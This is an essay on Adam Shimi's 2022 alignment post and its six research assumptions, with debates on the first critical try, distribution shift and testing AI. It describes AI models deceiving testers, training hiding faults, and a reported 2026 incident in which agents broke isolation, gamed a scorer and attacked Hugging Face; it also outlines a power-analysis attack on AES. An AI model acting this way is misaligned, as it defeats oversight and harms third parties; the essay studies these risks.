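# Adam Shimi's "Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment" (2022)

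## What epistemological vigilance means and what the post argues

*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) is an essay by Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. He published it on 6 June 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe, and Conjecture also put it on its own site. Shimi claims that scientists and engineers normally rely on six assumptions about whatever they study, often without noticing. He argues that all six are doubtful when they are studying a very powerful AI, so people trying to make such AI safe need to state each assumption and question it.

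Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outdo people at nearly any intellectual task. Shimi mostly prefers to write about "optimization", meaning pushing the physical world towards a chosen set of states. A company that drains a marsh to build houses is optimizing in this sense. Shimi uses the word regardless of who or what does the pushing, and applies it to markets and cancer cells as well as AI. How much optimization an AI can do depends on how well it can figure things out and change the world.

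Shimi worries about optimization that is "atomic", by which he means uninterruptible. The term comes from distributed computing, the study of many computers working on a shared task, where an operation is atomic if no other machine can step in halfway. A bank transfer, for example, should change both accounts or neither. Applied to AI, the word describes a change to the world that is complete before anyone manages to stop it, even if stopping it was physically possible.

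### From Bachelard to Bourdieu

Shimi found his title phrase in a French sociology textbook, *Le métier de sociologue* ("The Craft of Sociology", 1968), by Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron. They had borrowed it from the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard.

Bachelard taught physics in a provincial secondary school before he became a professor. Broady (1997), in *The epistemological tradition in French sociology*, writes that Bachelard followed the new physics closely while French philosophers went on treating space, time and mass much as Kant had. Bachelard concluded that errors are more stubborn than people suppose. In his view ignorance has a structure, and is not the blank to be filled by knowledge that scientists like to imagine. Old mistakes support one another, and researchers have to fight them again each time they learn something new. He called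 such mistakes obstacles and found them in his own thinking. In 1940 he published bar charts of his own notions of mass and energy, and the tallest bar in each stood for Newton's classical mechanics, decades after Einstein. He thought this perfectly normal. But if even Bachelard could not stop thinking in Newtonian terms, correcting a mistake once is plainly not enough, and researchers need something more like constant vigilance.

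Bourdieu, Chamboredon and Passeron wanted to give sociology the kind of philosophy that Bachelard had given physics. Everyone already has opinions about society, including sociologists, who can't leave everyday life behind when they work as physicists can. In *El oficio de sociólogo* (1975), the Spanish edition of their textbook, they therefore describe familiarity with the social world as the sociologist's main obstacle. As a remedy, they propose an attitude of vigilance, based on knowing one's errors and the mechanisms that produce them.

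They take from Bachelard the formula that a scientific fact is won, constructed and confirmed, in that order. Winning a fact means breaking with common-sense notions about it. Statistics can help by upsetting first impressions, and so can a critical look at everyday words. Constructing the object of study means choosing the criteria that define it, such as occupation, income and education, instead of relying on a common-sense picture of a "typical" person. Confirmation comes last, and a test is only as good as the assumptions built into it. Broady mentions the myth of inherited talent. A sociologist of education who starts from that notion has accepted an explanation common in schools before collecting any data, and good data will not correct the mistake.

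Bourdieu and colleagues distinguish vigilance from technical rigour, and they fear that rigour can displace it. A researcher trying to add another decimal place of precision may stop asking whether the instrument measures the right thing. They compare researchers obsessed with method to a patient of Freud's who spent his time cleaning his glasses and never put them on.

Shimi keeps the core of Bachelard's idea, using vigilance to mean constantly making explicit and questioning the assumptions behind one's notions, theories, models and experiments. He also keeps Bachelard's point that bad assumptions come back after they are removed.

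Shimi leaves out much of the original concept, however. The French authors wanted sociologists to study themselves, because the social conditions in which people do research make some errors likely. Shimi mentions the sociologist's own background in passing, but all six of his assumptions concern the problem rather than the people working on it. He does not ask who pays alignment researchers, where they trained, or which conclusions would suit them. In 1968 the French authors mainly targeted common sense, along with sociologists who copied a caricature of the natural sciences, whereas Shimi targets the actual working habits of physicists and engineers, which have an excellent record. His fairly thin version of the concept is enough for his argument, though a small, young field might have been a good subject for the self-study he left out.

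### Two examples from sociology

Before turning to AI, Shimi gives two examples of how a respectable method can hide an assumption.

The random survey is one example. Pollsters choose people at random so that the sample will resemble the population, and for many purposes this works very well. But they are assuming that the phenomenon does not depend on the fine structure of the social network, meaning who is connected to whom. Suppose a city has a million inhabitants with twenty friends each, which makes ten million friendships. A random sample of a thousand people will contain both members of only about ten of those friendships. If opinions in the city spread from friend to friend, the survey will record the opinions but almost none of the paths by which they spread. Pollsters can recover some of this information by asking people about their friends, but they first have to suspect that it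 matters.

In the other example, a researcher asks children to sort their play activities into three predefined categories, then takes their sorting as evidence that the categories are real. But the children had no way to answer that there are five kinds of play, or that the scheme makes no sense to them. They would probably have sorted their activities into any three categories they were given. The French textbook gives a related warning about scholars who look for the essence of play merely because ordinary language has one word for children's games, the Olympic games and games with words.

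The children's task is a bad test, and a careful colleague would catch it. Random sampling, however, is a good method that fails under particular conditions, and the survey results don't show whether those conditions hold. The difference matters for alignment because most of Shimi's six assumptions are of this second, more awkward kind.

### The argument

Shimi begins from the premise that research always rests on assumptions which researchers rarely state. This is hard to dispute; nobody could start work if they had to defend everything first. He then lists six that he considers unsafe in alignment:

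- Boundedness: the forces a solution must withstand have limits, and researchers can estimate them.
- Direct access: the object of study exists, and researchers can experiment on it.
- Iterability: researchers can try, fail safely and try again.
- Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of its future.
- Closedness: researchers can separate the object of study from the rest of the world without losing what matters.
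- The Newtonian assumption: a system responds to an intervention in a straightforward, predictable way.

Shimi calls the list his current best model, and he got its last two assumptions by splitting one in two while writing the post.

His next premise is that each assumption already causes trouble in other fields, such as distributed computing, archaeology, the prevention of nuclear war, finance, computer security and cancer research. These examples show that the doubts are not special pleading by alignment researchers, and they suggest where those researchers might look for help. They also make the doubts less frightening, since archaeologists learn about the past even though they cannot rerun it.

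Shimi then claims that alignment is unique because all six assumptions fail together. This is the weakest step in his argument. He doesn't compare fields systematically, and his own example of nuclear war casts doubt on the claim. People trying to prevent a nuclear war cannot rehearse it safely, have no past exchange between nuclear powers to study, and face opponents who react to every precaution. Arguably, then, three of the six assumptions fail there too, and one could probably make a case for more.

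The conclusion does not depend on uniqueness. Researchers should examine an assumption if it is doubtful and much depends on it, whether or not five others are doubtful too. The combination gives them a reason not to copy another field's way of coping wholesale. Archaeologists do without experiments on the past, but an archaeologist's mistake does not prevent anyone from correcting it later. Shimi also thinks some of the failures make others worse, so treating them one at a time could understate the difficulty.

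### A modest claim and a strong one

Shimi asks something fairly mild of his readers: "You don't have to accept the issues, just to grapple with them." Someone who believes that one of the assumptions does hold for advanced AI is welcome to argue for it. He wants to prevent assumptions from shaping the research without ever being debated.

Shimi hopes for three benefits. People who disagree might find out what they actually disagree about, and newcomers might avoid some common traps. He also wanted a list of problems to keep in mind while he reads the history of science and technology. He was following advice, which the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota attributed to Richard Feynman, to keep a dozen favourite problems in your head and test every new trick you learn against each of them.

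Shimi goes much further in the appendix, where he gives the view of his employer, Conjecture. The company expects all the assumptions to "break by default", and so thinks researchers must either solve alignment without them or find a way to enforce some version of them. He adds that the essay came out of discussions there about why alignment is hard and why many standard machine learning approaches would fail.

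These positions need different amounts of evidence. A debate is justified if an assumption might be false and the error would have serious consequences. Justifying Conjecture's forecast requires showing that each of the six assumptions will fail unless somebody intervenes. A reader could accept the case for debate but reject the forecast, for example after examining the list and concluding that four of the six are fine.

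The body of the essay is not quite neutral between them, though. Shimi gives "reasons for vigilance" under every assumption but never gives reasons for confidence. He concedes that there is little merit in solving a harder problem than necessary, but a newcomer who learned the subject from this list would learn only the case against each assumption.

### Earlier work, and "AGI Ruin"

Shimi writes in a footnote that most of the post's content had already appeared elsewhere, in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and later thinkers. Yudkowsky has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, and Bostrom is the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. Shimi saw his own contribution as making the assumptions explicit and putting them in one place.

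Some of it had also appeared in his own work. In October 2021 he published "On Solving Problems Before They Appear", the first post in *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, a series about how alignment researchers come to know things. He asked readers to imagine trying to cure a disease that does not exist yet, when they could neither collect data on it nor test drugs against it. He thought alignment researchers were in much the same position with human-level AI, and possibly a worse one, since they might get only one chance to apply the cure. The post already covers direct access and iterability, two of the later six.

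The 2021 post mainly proposed alternatives to the standard methods of science and engineering, which Shimi argued lose many of their usual guarantees in alignment. He wanted researchers to use every other way of producing knowledge they could find, as long as they said which one they were using. His favourite source was theoretical computer science. Researchers in that field had spent decades on the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They proved that certain techniques could never settle it by themselves, which lets them dismiss many attempted proofs at a glance. Shimi saw Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, as a similar barrier. It lets researchers reject, without building the AI, arguments that it will be good merely because it is clever. By June 2022 he was focusing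 less on methods researchers might borrow and more on the assumptions that make their ordinary methods risky.

The day before Shimi's essay came out, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He described it as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He set a very low standard for success and would accept an AGI that carried out some hugely important task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in six months. Shimi does not mention the list, and given his account of discussions inside Conjecture, there is no good reason to read his essay as a reply. Yudkowsky wanted to refute, one by one, the reasons people give for expecting to survive,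 whereas Shimi says he is not trying to convince anyone of doom. Yudkowsky locates most of the danger in the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI at a level where failure would be fatal and nobody could try again. Shimi comes closest to him in doubting iterability, which is essentially the same worry.

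## Limits, direct access and repeated trials

### Boundedness

Engineers usually know roughly what their work must withstand. A bridge designer, for example, estimates the heaviest traffic and the strongest wind, then adds a margin. Shimi uses "boundedness" for the assumption that such limits exist. He doubts that it holds for advanced AI because the only known limits on how much such a system could optimize the world are the laws of physics, which are far too loose to serve as a useful bound.

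Yudkowsky gives an example of such a limit in *AGI Ruin*. For any mind, however clever, each bit of information it could not already predict can at best halve the number of remaining hypotheses. But this limit is too loose to be much use to a designer, because 128 such bits would let an ideal learner pick one hypothesis out of 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and people need vastly more evidence than that to learn anything complicated.

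The same number gives cryptographers a useful limit. A common type of cipher scrambles messages with a secret key of 128 binary digits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An attacker who tries 10¹² keys a second needs about 3.4 × 10²⁶ seconds to try them all, which is about 10¹⁹ years, or nearly a billion times the age of the universe. A billion such attackers would still need about ten billion years, so the cipher's designers can ignore this attack. But they are relying on a bound on the attacker's computing power. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key at once and read the message by keeping the result that made sense.

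Shimi writes that none of the cryptographic tools people "love and use" would survive an attacker like that. An older tool, the one-time pad, would. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and never reuse it. Someone who tries every key on a six-letter message will get "attack", "picnic" and every other six-letter string, and can't tell which is the real message. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this secrecy is perfect. But the two sides must first secretly exchange as much key as they will ever send in messages. So a solution can exist without limits on the attacker, but this one is very different from the ordinary solution and too inconvenient for most purposes.

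Sometimes no such solution exists. Suppose several computers must agree whether to approve a payment, and one of them might crash. If every message arrives within a second, the others can wait two seconds and then assume a silent machine has crashed. If messages can take any length of time, the others can't tell whether a silent machine has crashed or is just slow, however long they wait. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that in this second case no deterministic procedure (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee agreement, even if at most one machine crashes.

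Their proof first finds a starting position that leaves both answers possible. If every machine starts with "no", the answer must be no, and if every machine starts with "yes", it must be yes. If each starting position settled the answer, switching the machines from no to yes one at a time would have to flip the answer between two positions that differ in only one machine's vote. But that machine might crash before sending anything, and the others would then behave identically in both positions and reach the same answer. So at least one starting position leaves the answer open. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then show that somebody who controls the delays can keep it open forever by holding messages back just long enough.

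Engineers have found a partial workaround. Many databases use procedures that never let two machines commit to different answers, however slow the network gets. These procedures need the network to be reasonably fast only so that they can finish. If delays exceed the assumed bound, the system stalls, but nobody loses money. An alignment method with this property would be very attractive, because users who guessed wrong about an AI's limits would lose only some work.

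Shimi accepts three responses when a bound is missing. Researchers can solve the problem without one, find a real bound that is small enough to help, or enforce a bound on what the AI can do and solve the problem within it. He objects to assuming a bound merely because it makes a proof work, which he calls "not an argument, just a wish".

A limit enforced on one AI does not restrain anyone else's, even though enforcement sounds the most practical of these options. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one will not stop another company from building something dangerous six months later. An enforced limit would have to cover every developer, so it would depend on governments at least as much as on engineers.

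Two readers of Shimi's essay argued about whether a natural bound might exist. One was optimistic because engineers have already optimized the world a great deal, so it is far from certain that a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than any human) could do things that people cannot. The other replied that the question is how fast it could do them. If an AI took a year or two to invent weapons that people would have needed a century to invent and learn to defend against, the fact that people could eventually have done the same would not make them safer. This reply seems right. A limit on what any mind can achieve protects people only if they are close to it, so a useful bound would have to limit speed as well as skill.

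### Direct access and iterability

People who study fluids or brains have direct access to them. They can check a theory against the actual fluid or brain, and they often collect a lot of data before they have any theory. Shimi wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers could not do this because nobody had yet built an AI that optimizes the world as strongly as the ones they worry about.

Shimi's comparison with archaeologists, geologists and evolutionary biologists may be too encouraging, because the past they study has left traces. In 1980, for example, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium in clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out, and inferred that an asteroid had hit the Earth. Geologists later identified the crater in Mexico. A future AI has left no traces to study. Researchers can study its predecessors, but they must then argue that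 what they learn will carry over.

Shimi thinks that waiting to study the real thing when it arrives relies on iterability, the chance to fail safely and try again, which he also doubts. His example of iteration at its best is the Apollo programme. The Saturn V's engines shook the rocket lengthwise, other engines blew up, and metal sheets warped in simulated space temperatures. NASA's engineers tested everything in as many conditions as they could and fixed it until it stopped breaking. They also added backup systems, but Shimi doubts these would have been enough without the testing.

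Apollo also shows that iteration requires a programme to survive its failures, even the worst one. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and carried on. But nobody could rehearse a complete landing on the Moon. The crew of Apollo 10 flew to within about fifteen kilometres of the surface and came home, and the next crew landed at the first attempt. So a first try can succeed if people have tested nearly everything that goes into it and understand the remaining step well. NASA knew the Moon's gravity and could calculate the descent, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI that is about to become able to overpower its makers.

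Shimi therefore argues that researchers must either solve alignment before they run such a system or find a guarantee that they can experiment on it safely, which he considers almost as hard. The missing bound makes this harder, because nobody can say how bad a failed first try would be. If the first try might be fatal, researchers have to start work before they have anything to study.

### The first critical try

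Yudkowsky makes the best-known version of this argument in point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, on the first critical try. For example, an AI with the wrong goals might get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble the ingredients of a microscopic weapon. He grants that developers can first learn "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but once they run a dangerous one, they can no longer learn from a sufficiently bad mistake. He thinks that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would find out within a century which ideas work.

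In point 13 he argues that weaker systems will not show many of the problems that matter. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Knowing nothing else, he guesses that about half of the problems first appear after this one, when the AI may already be hiding things. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all of the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. The argument doesn't depend on the guess of half, because it would hold with only a few late problems if any of them were fatal.

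Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied that June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He complains that Yudkowsky often moves from the first claim to the claim that such learning is impossible. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, for example, and could test methods on them. Christiano worries mainly that nothing forces anyone to do this work. Companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so they may carry on until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science.

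The complaint may fit other things Yudkowsky has written, but it hardly fits point 3, where he explicitly allows for learning from weaker systems. The two men actually disagree about whether people will learn enough.

Christiano also has a neat answer to point 13, which is that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die anyway, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the problems it was hiding. The fact that deception hides other problems therefore makes little difference to the overall odds. But this works only if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. An AI that has stopped deceiving its testers may get the same scores as one that has become better at deceiving them.

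John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took up this difficulty in August 2022 in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but the customers are no better off and the hidden faults go unfixed. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI, has the same flaw. People rate a model's behaviour, and training favours whatever they rate highly. This removes the faults that raters notice and keeps those they miss.

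Trial and error can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works perfectly, and he publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to show up.

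Wentworth concludes that researchers should mostly prepare for worlds where trial and error fails, because humanity probably survives in the others anyway. This advice includes no estimate of how likely those worlds are, and it assumes that research can do some good in such worlds even though most technical progress has depended on trial and error.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, did try to estimate the chance of success in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). He imagines a very careful project that trains an AI of roughly human level to accept correction and shutdown, while specialists inspect its internals and set traps for it. Harms thinks that trying to reach superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail, but he doubts that anyone can know it would. He gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception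 50%, and confusion about what to aim for 70%, and he presents these figures as thinking out loud. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but no more than 30%.

A commenter objected that training can reward an AI for reporting that it has searched its own mind for schemes, but cannot check that it really searched. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A pupil might be cheating, but each harder test he passes, alone in a room, is still evidence that he understands. Algebra suits this argument better than honesty does, because faking every possible algebra test would more or less require knowing algebra, while a very good liar could fake every test of honesty.

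### One shot or many

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the first critical try at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into Before, when AI cannot kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Developers have to align AI Before, and that alignment has to hold After. In the book's online supplement, they imagine testing a colleague, Bob, as a candidate for national dictator by making him pretend dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour proves little.

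Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that AI has improved continuously so far and that he expects this to continue. In his view, many AIs would do an intern's work, then a manager's, then a mayor's. If they had bad intentions, some would reveal them long before anyone gave them a dictator's power, because "current AI systems are not perfect at anything". Barak doesn't think AI will be safe by default, but he expects that if people fail to make it safe, they will have missed many chances to do so.

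Yudkowsky answered in the discussion under Barak's post that continuous progress changes nothing essential, because at some point failure still starts to kill the people who would have learned from it. Another commenter described when Barak's hope would fail. If AIs can reliably hide their aims above some level of skill, but can take over only at a much higher level, researchers can catch and study only the less skilled AIs, and their methods must also work on the AIs they never catch. Barak agreed that scheming is among the harder things to study, but still expected useful lessons from current models. He is probably right about the many shots if AIs learn to hide their aims only shortly before they could take over, but most of those shots disappear if AIs learn this much earlier.

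In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated his case in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He now stresses that earlier learning helps a great deal but may still not be enough. NASA's engineers had built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that they could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 an update to manage its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked during eleven months in space, even though its designers had earlier probes to learn from and knew the relevant physics.

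Viking is the better analogy, because an AI that resists correction would also disable the means of repairing it. But space probes sometimes work, and no one can infer from these stories how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones. Several readers of the essay made this point, and one called the whole dispute quantitative.

### What researchers can already study

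Researchers now have more to study than they did when Shimi wrote. Barak pointed out that current AI systems sometimes scheme, hack and lie, and that developers can often trace this to training that, for example, rewards a model for pleasing its users or passing coding tests. He and his colleagues had also published a paper in which they observed that models had some tendency to act covertly.

These are real failures that people can examine, and they are well short of catastrophe. But a commenter who had also worked on the paper disagreed with Barak about what would come next. Models are getting better at recognising tests, and companies have commercial reasons to train them directly against whatever misbehaviour they see. The observed rate of misbehaviour would then fall to zero, which would look like progress whether or not anybody had fixed the cause. This would repeat the problem in Wentworth's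 dashboard example, with an AI in place of the developers.

Researchers may also run short of time. Barak cites a graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of tasks AI can do roughly quadruples every year. He finds this reassuring because he expects clear gaps between AI that matches one top hacker, a top team and the best national agencies. But at that rate, task length doubles every six months, so if a company needs three months to understand a failure, its newest models can by then handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the failed model could.

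One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay described the whole problem as one of control, which depends on whether a system goes off course faster than people can correct it. By that measure, continuous progress is reassuring only while the corrections keep up. The reader applied this to the fall of France in 1940, another of Yudkowsky's examples. French commanders expected the Germans to advance more slowly than they did and their own troops to mobilise faster.

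## Averages, closed systems and predictable reactions

### Relaxed ergodicity

Even researchers who could safely study a powerful AI would still have to predict what it will do next. Physicists can often make such predictions without much detail. A single gas molecule in a box, followed for long enough, spends half its time in the left half of the box. At any one moment, about half of all the molecules are there too. Physicists call a system ergodic if these two kinds of average agree. In symbols, for almost every starting point,

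lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f(x(t)) dt = ∫ f(x) dμ(x)

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, f is whatever the physicist measures, and μ gives the probability of each possible state. The left side averages f over one very long history, and the right side averages it over all possible states.

The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose many gamblers toss fair coins, and heads multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 while tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a toss, so after 100 tosses it is about 130 times the original stake, because a few gamblers win enormous amounts. But a gambler who gets fifty heads and fifty tails has 0.9⁵⁰ of the stake left, or about half a percent. Shimi has cases like this in mind when he mentions Extremistan, the writer Nassim Taleb's name for settings where one outlier can matter more than everything that came before.

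Shimi's assumption is looser than the physicists' definition. He assumes only that averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of its future, for almost all the paths it might take. Many systems that fail the strict definition satisfy his assumption. For example, a cup of coffee cools and never returns to its earlier temperatures, but anyone can estimate how warm it will be in ten minutes. The standard definition also treats the probabilities in μ as fixed, whereas Shimi's concern is that strong optimization changes them. Statisticians call fixed probabilities "stationarity", a more accurate name for his assumption.

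Optimization can make a rare outcome likely even when the average attempt is no better than before, because only one attempt has to succeed. Someone who types six random digits into a door with a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, and anyone who watched people try this all afternoon would expect the door to stay shut. But a machine that makes a million random guesses opens it with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With five million guesses, the probability is over 99%.

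The same arithmetic also limits the argument, because a million guesses at a thirty-digit code have about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of succeeding. How far an AI could shift the odds therefore depends on how well it can search, and nobody has a useful bound on that. Shimi thinks researchers can at least say something about the direction of the shift. He cites instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal.

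### The dispute over distribution shift

In machine learning, a "distribution shift" is a difference between the conditions in which developers train a system and those in which people use it. Yudkowsky thinks alignment has to hold across an enormous one. In point 10 of *AGI Ruin* he argues that developers can't train a deadly AI by letting it act, seeing whether it kills anyone, and correcting it. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, and its good behaviour must then carry over to when it is stronger. In point 12 he adds that greater intelligence is itself a drastic shift, because a more intelligent AI has new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking. He also warns that problems may return after a patch seemed to fix them.

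In the ninth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answers that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap. He argues that developers keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so they never have to make alignment hold across the whole increase in capability at once. He also expects early powerful AIs to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and combine those skills in large projects, so nobody would have to train one by letting it fail repeatedly at something huge and dangerous.

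This answers point 12 well but point 10 less well. Gradual training makes each increase in intelligence smaller, but a small increase can still greatly change what an AI can do. For example, a bank clerk who learns the last digit of the safe's combination can now rob the bank, despite being hardly any cleverer than the day before.

Elsewhere in his list, Christiano concedes that at some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all perform well in training, because this preserves their influence. That counts against his position here. Gradual training would help much more if trainers could first learn to tell the motives apart. Christiano seems about right in his eighth disagreement, where he says that Yudkowsky reasons too loosely about how training carries over to new conditions, and that researchers can learn a lot about this in advance but mostly didn't know the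 answers in 2022.

### Closedness

Scientists get much of their understanding by isolating one thing from the rest of the world. Shimi calls the assumption that they can do this safely "closedness". His main example of its failure is the side-channel attack, in which someone breaks a security system by using a detail its designers left out of their model, such as how much electricity a chip consumes. Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) that attackers might recover secret keys just by timing a computer's calculations.

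In *Introduction to differential power analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) explain how to do something similar by measuring a chip's power use. They attack AES-128, a standard cipher whose 128-bit key consists of sixteen bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Early in the calculation, the chip combines each byte of the message with one byte of the key and looks up the result in a public table. The attacker records the chip's power use while it encrypts 4,000 known messages.

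The attacker then guesses the first byte of the key. For each message, the guess points to a table entry whose last binary digit is 0 or 1. The attacker sorts the 4,000 recordings into two piles by that digit and compares their average power use. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is more or less random and the averages come out nearly equal, but if it is right, they differ noticeably when the chip handles that entry.

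On the smart card that Kocher and colleagues tested, the power readings at that moment averaged 116.9 units when the digit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings varied by about ten units, so a single recording is almost useless. But with roughly 2,000 recordings in each pile, the random error in the difference between the averages is about a third of a unit, so the five-unit gap is unmistakable. The attacker can reuse the same recordings to test each of the sixteen bytes separately, with at most 256 values per byte. This takes at most 4,096 guesses, compared with the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys that made the cipher look safe.

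The attack leaves the cipher's mathematics intact. The cipher is still strong against attackers who see only its inputs and outputs, the kind cryptographers had tested it against. Engineers can also build systems that stay secure when the hardware leaks information, and Kocher and colleagues describe some ways to do this. So a failure of closedness need not be permanent, but to fix it, someone has to discover the channel, preferably before an attacker does.

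Shimi thought that applied AI researchers were less alert to this problem than theorists, perhaps because machine learning usually treats its systems as closed. An incident in July 2026, four years after he wrote, supports his view. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

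Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes, so some of the finer details are uncertain.

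The people running the test had relied on two boundaries, one separating the agents from each other and one separating the test from the outside world, and both failed. The agents communicated through a system that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose, which resembled a side channel. Better engineering might have kept the test sealed, and the incident doesn't prove that nobody can isolate such agents. But the leaky smart card was an engineering problem too. In both cases the designers left out a detail that mattered, and in July hundreds of agents were searching for such details.

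The events before the break-in also fit Christiano's picture of gradual change better than a sudden leap. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the activity leading up to it began in May. OpenAI found that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". But continuous training corrects only what the trainers notice, and OpenAI did not act on the early signs in time and learned of the break-in about a week late.

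Forlini reports that the agents behaved worst when they had a long time to spend on a task that might be impossible. This suggests that a change in the task can expose bad behaviour even if the model is no more intelligent. Gradual increases in capability would not protect developers from that kind of distribution shift.

### The Newtonian assumption

In Newton's mechanics, someone who knows the forces on an object can calculate how it will move. Shimi uses "Newtonian" for the assumption that a system reacts to interventions in a similarly straightforward way. He was unhappy with the name and asked readers for a better one.

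One reader, Robert Kirk, replied that Shimi seemed to be describing two different things. The broad one is that AI training and the world are complex systems, so an intervention may not have its obvious effect, or its side effects may outweigh that effect. The narrow one is that a strong optimizer will find a path to its goal if one exists, so blocking only some of the paths achieves nothing, and can do harm if the remaining ones are worse. Kirk suggested calling the broad version "non-complexity" or "linear/predictable responses", and the narrow one "incremental improvement is ok", a name he admitted was pretty bad.

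Shimi answered that the broad version pointed at what he meant but was still confusing. The assumption, he explained, is that people can predict an intervention's result without understanding the mechanism in detail, because the mechanism is straightforward. Someone at Conjecture had also proposed "linear", but Shimi objected that Newtonian physics isn't linear. Kirk then suggested "simple dynamics" or "predictable dynamics".

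"Predictable dynamics" is the best of these. Newton's laws can produce motion that nobody can forecast for long, as when three stars of similar mass orbit one another. But the essay is closer to the narrow reading than Shimi's reply is. It describes strong optimization as taking different paths to the same results, and gives deception as an example. The distinction matters in practice because the broad reading is a warning against trusting any prediction until the mechanism is clear, while the narrow one is itself a prediction that an optimizer will get around a partial fix.

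Shimi mentions cancer research, where a drug that blocks some signalling pathways may push the cancer towards the others. He names no drug, but vemurafenib is a good test of this idea. Some cancers have a mutation in the BRAF gene that keeps a chain of growth signals switched on, and vemurafenib blocks the faulty protein the gene makes. Drugs of this type shrink tumours in about 50–80% of patients with BRAF-mutant melanoma, a skin cancer (Ahronian and Corcoran, 2015, *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer*).

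Vemurafenib worked less well in bowel cancer with the same mutation, though a doctor might have expected a similar result. In *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*, by Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015), one of 21 patients (about 5%) had a partial response and seven had stable disease, according to the review *BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer*. The median time before the disease got worse was 2.1 months.

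Corcoran (2012), in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium*, attributes the difference to these drugs shutting the growth pathway down completely in melanoma but only briefly in bowel cancer. Bowel cancer cells have more of a receptor called EGFR, which switches the pathway back on by another route. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the signal in laboratory cells had recovered after 24 hours.

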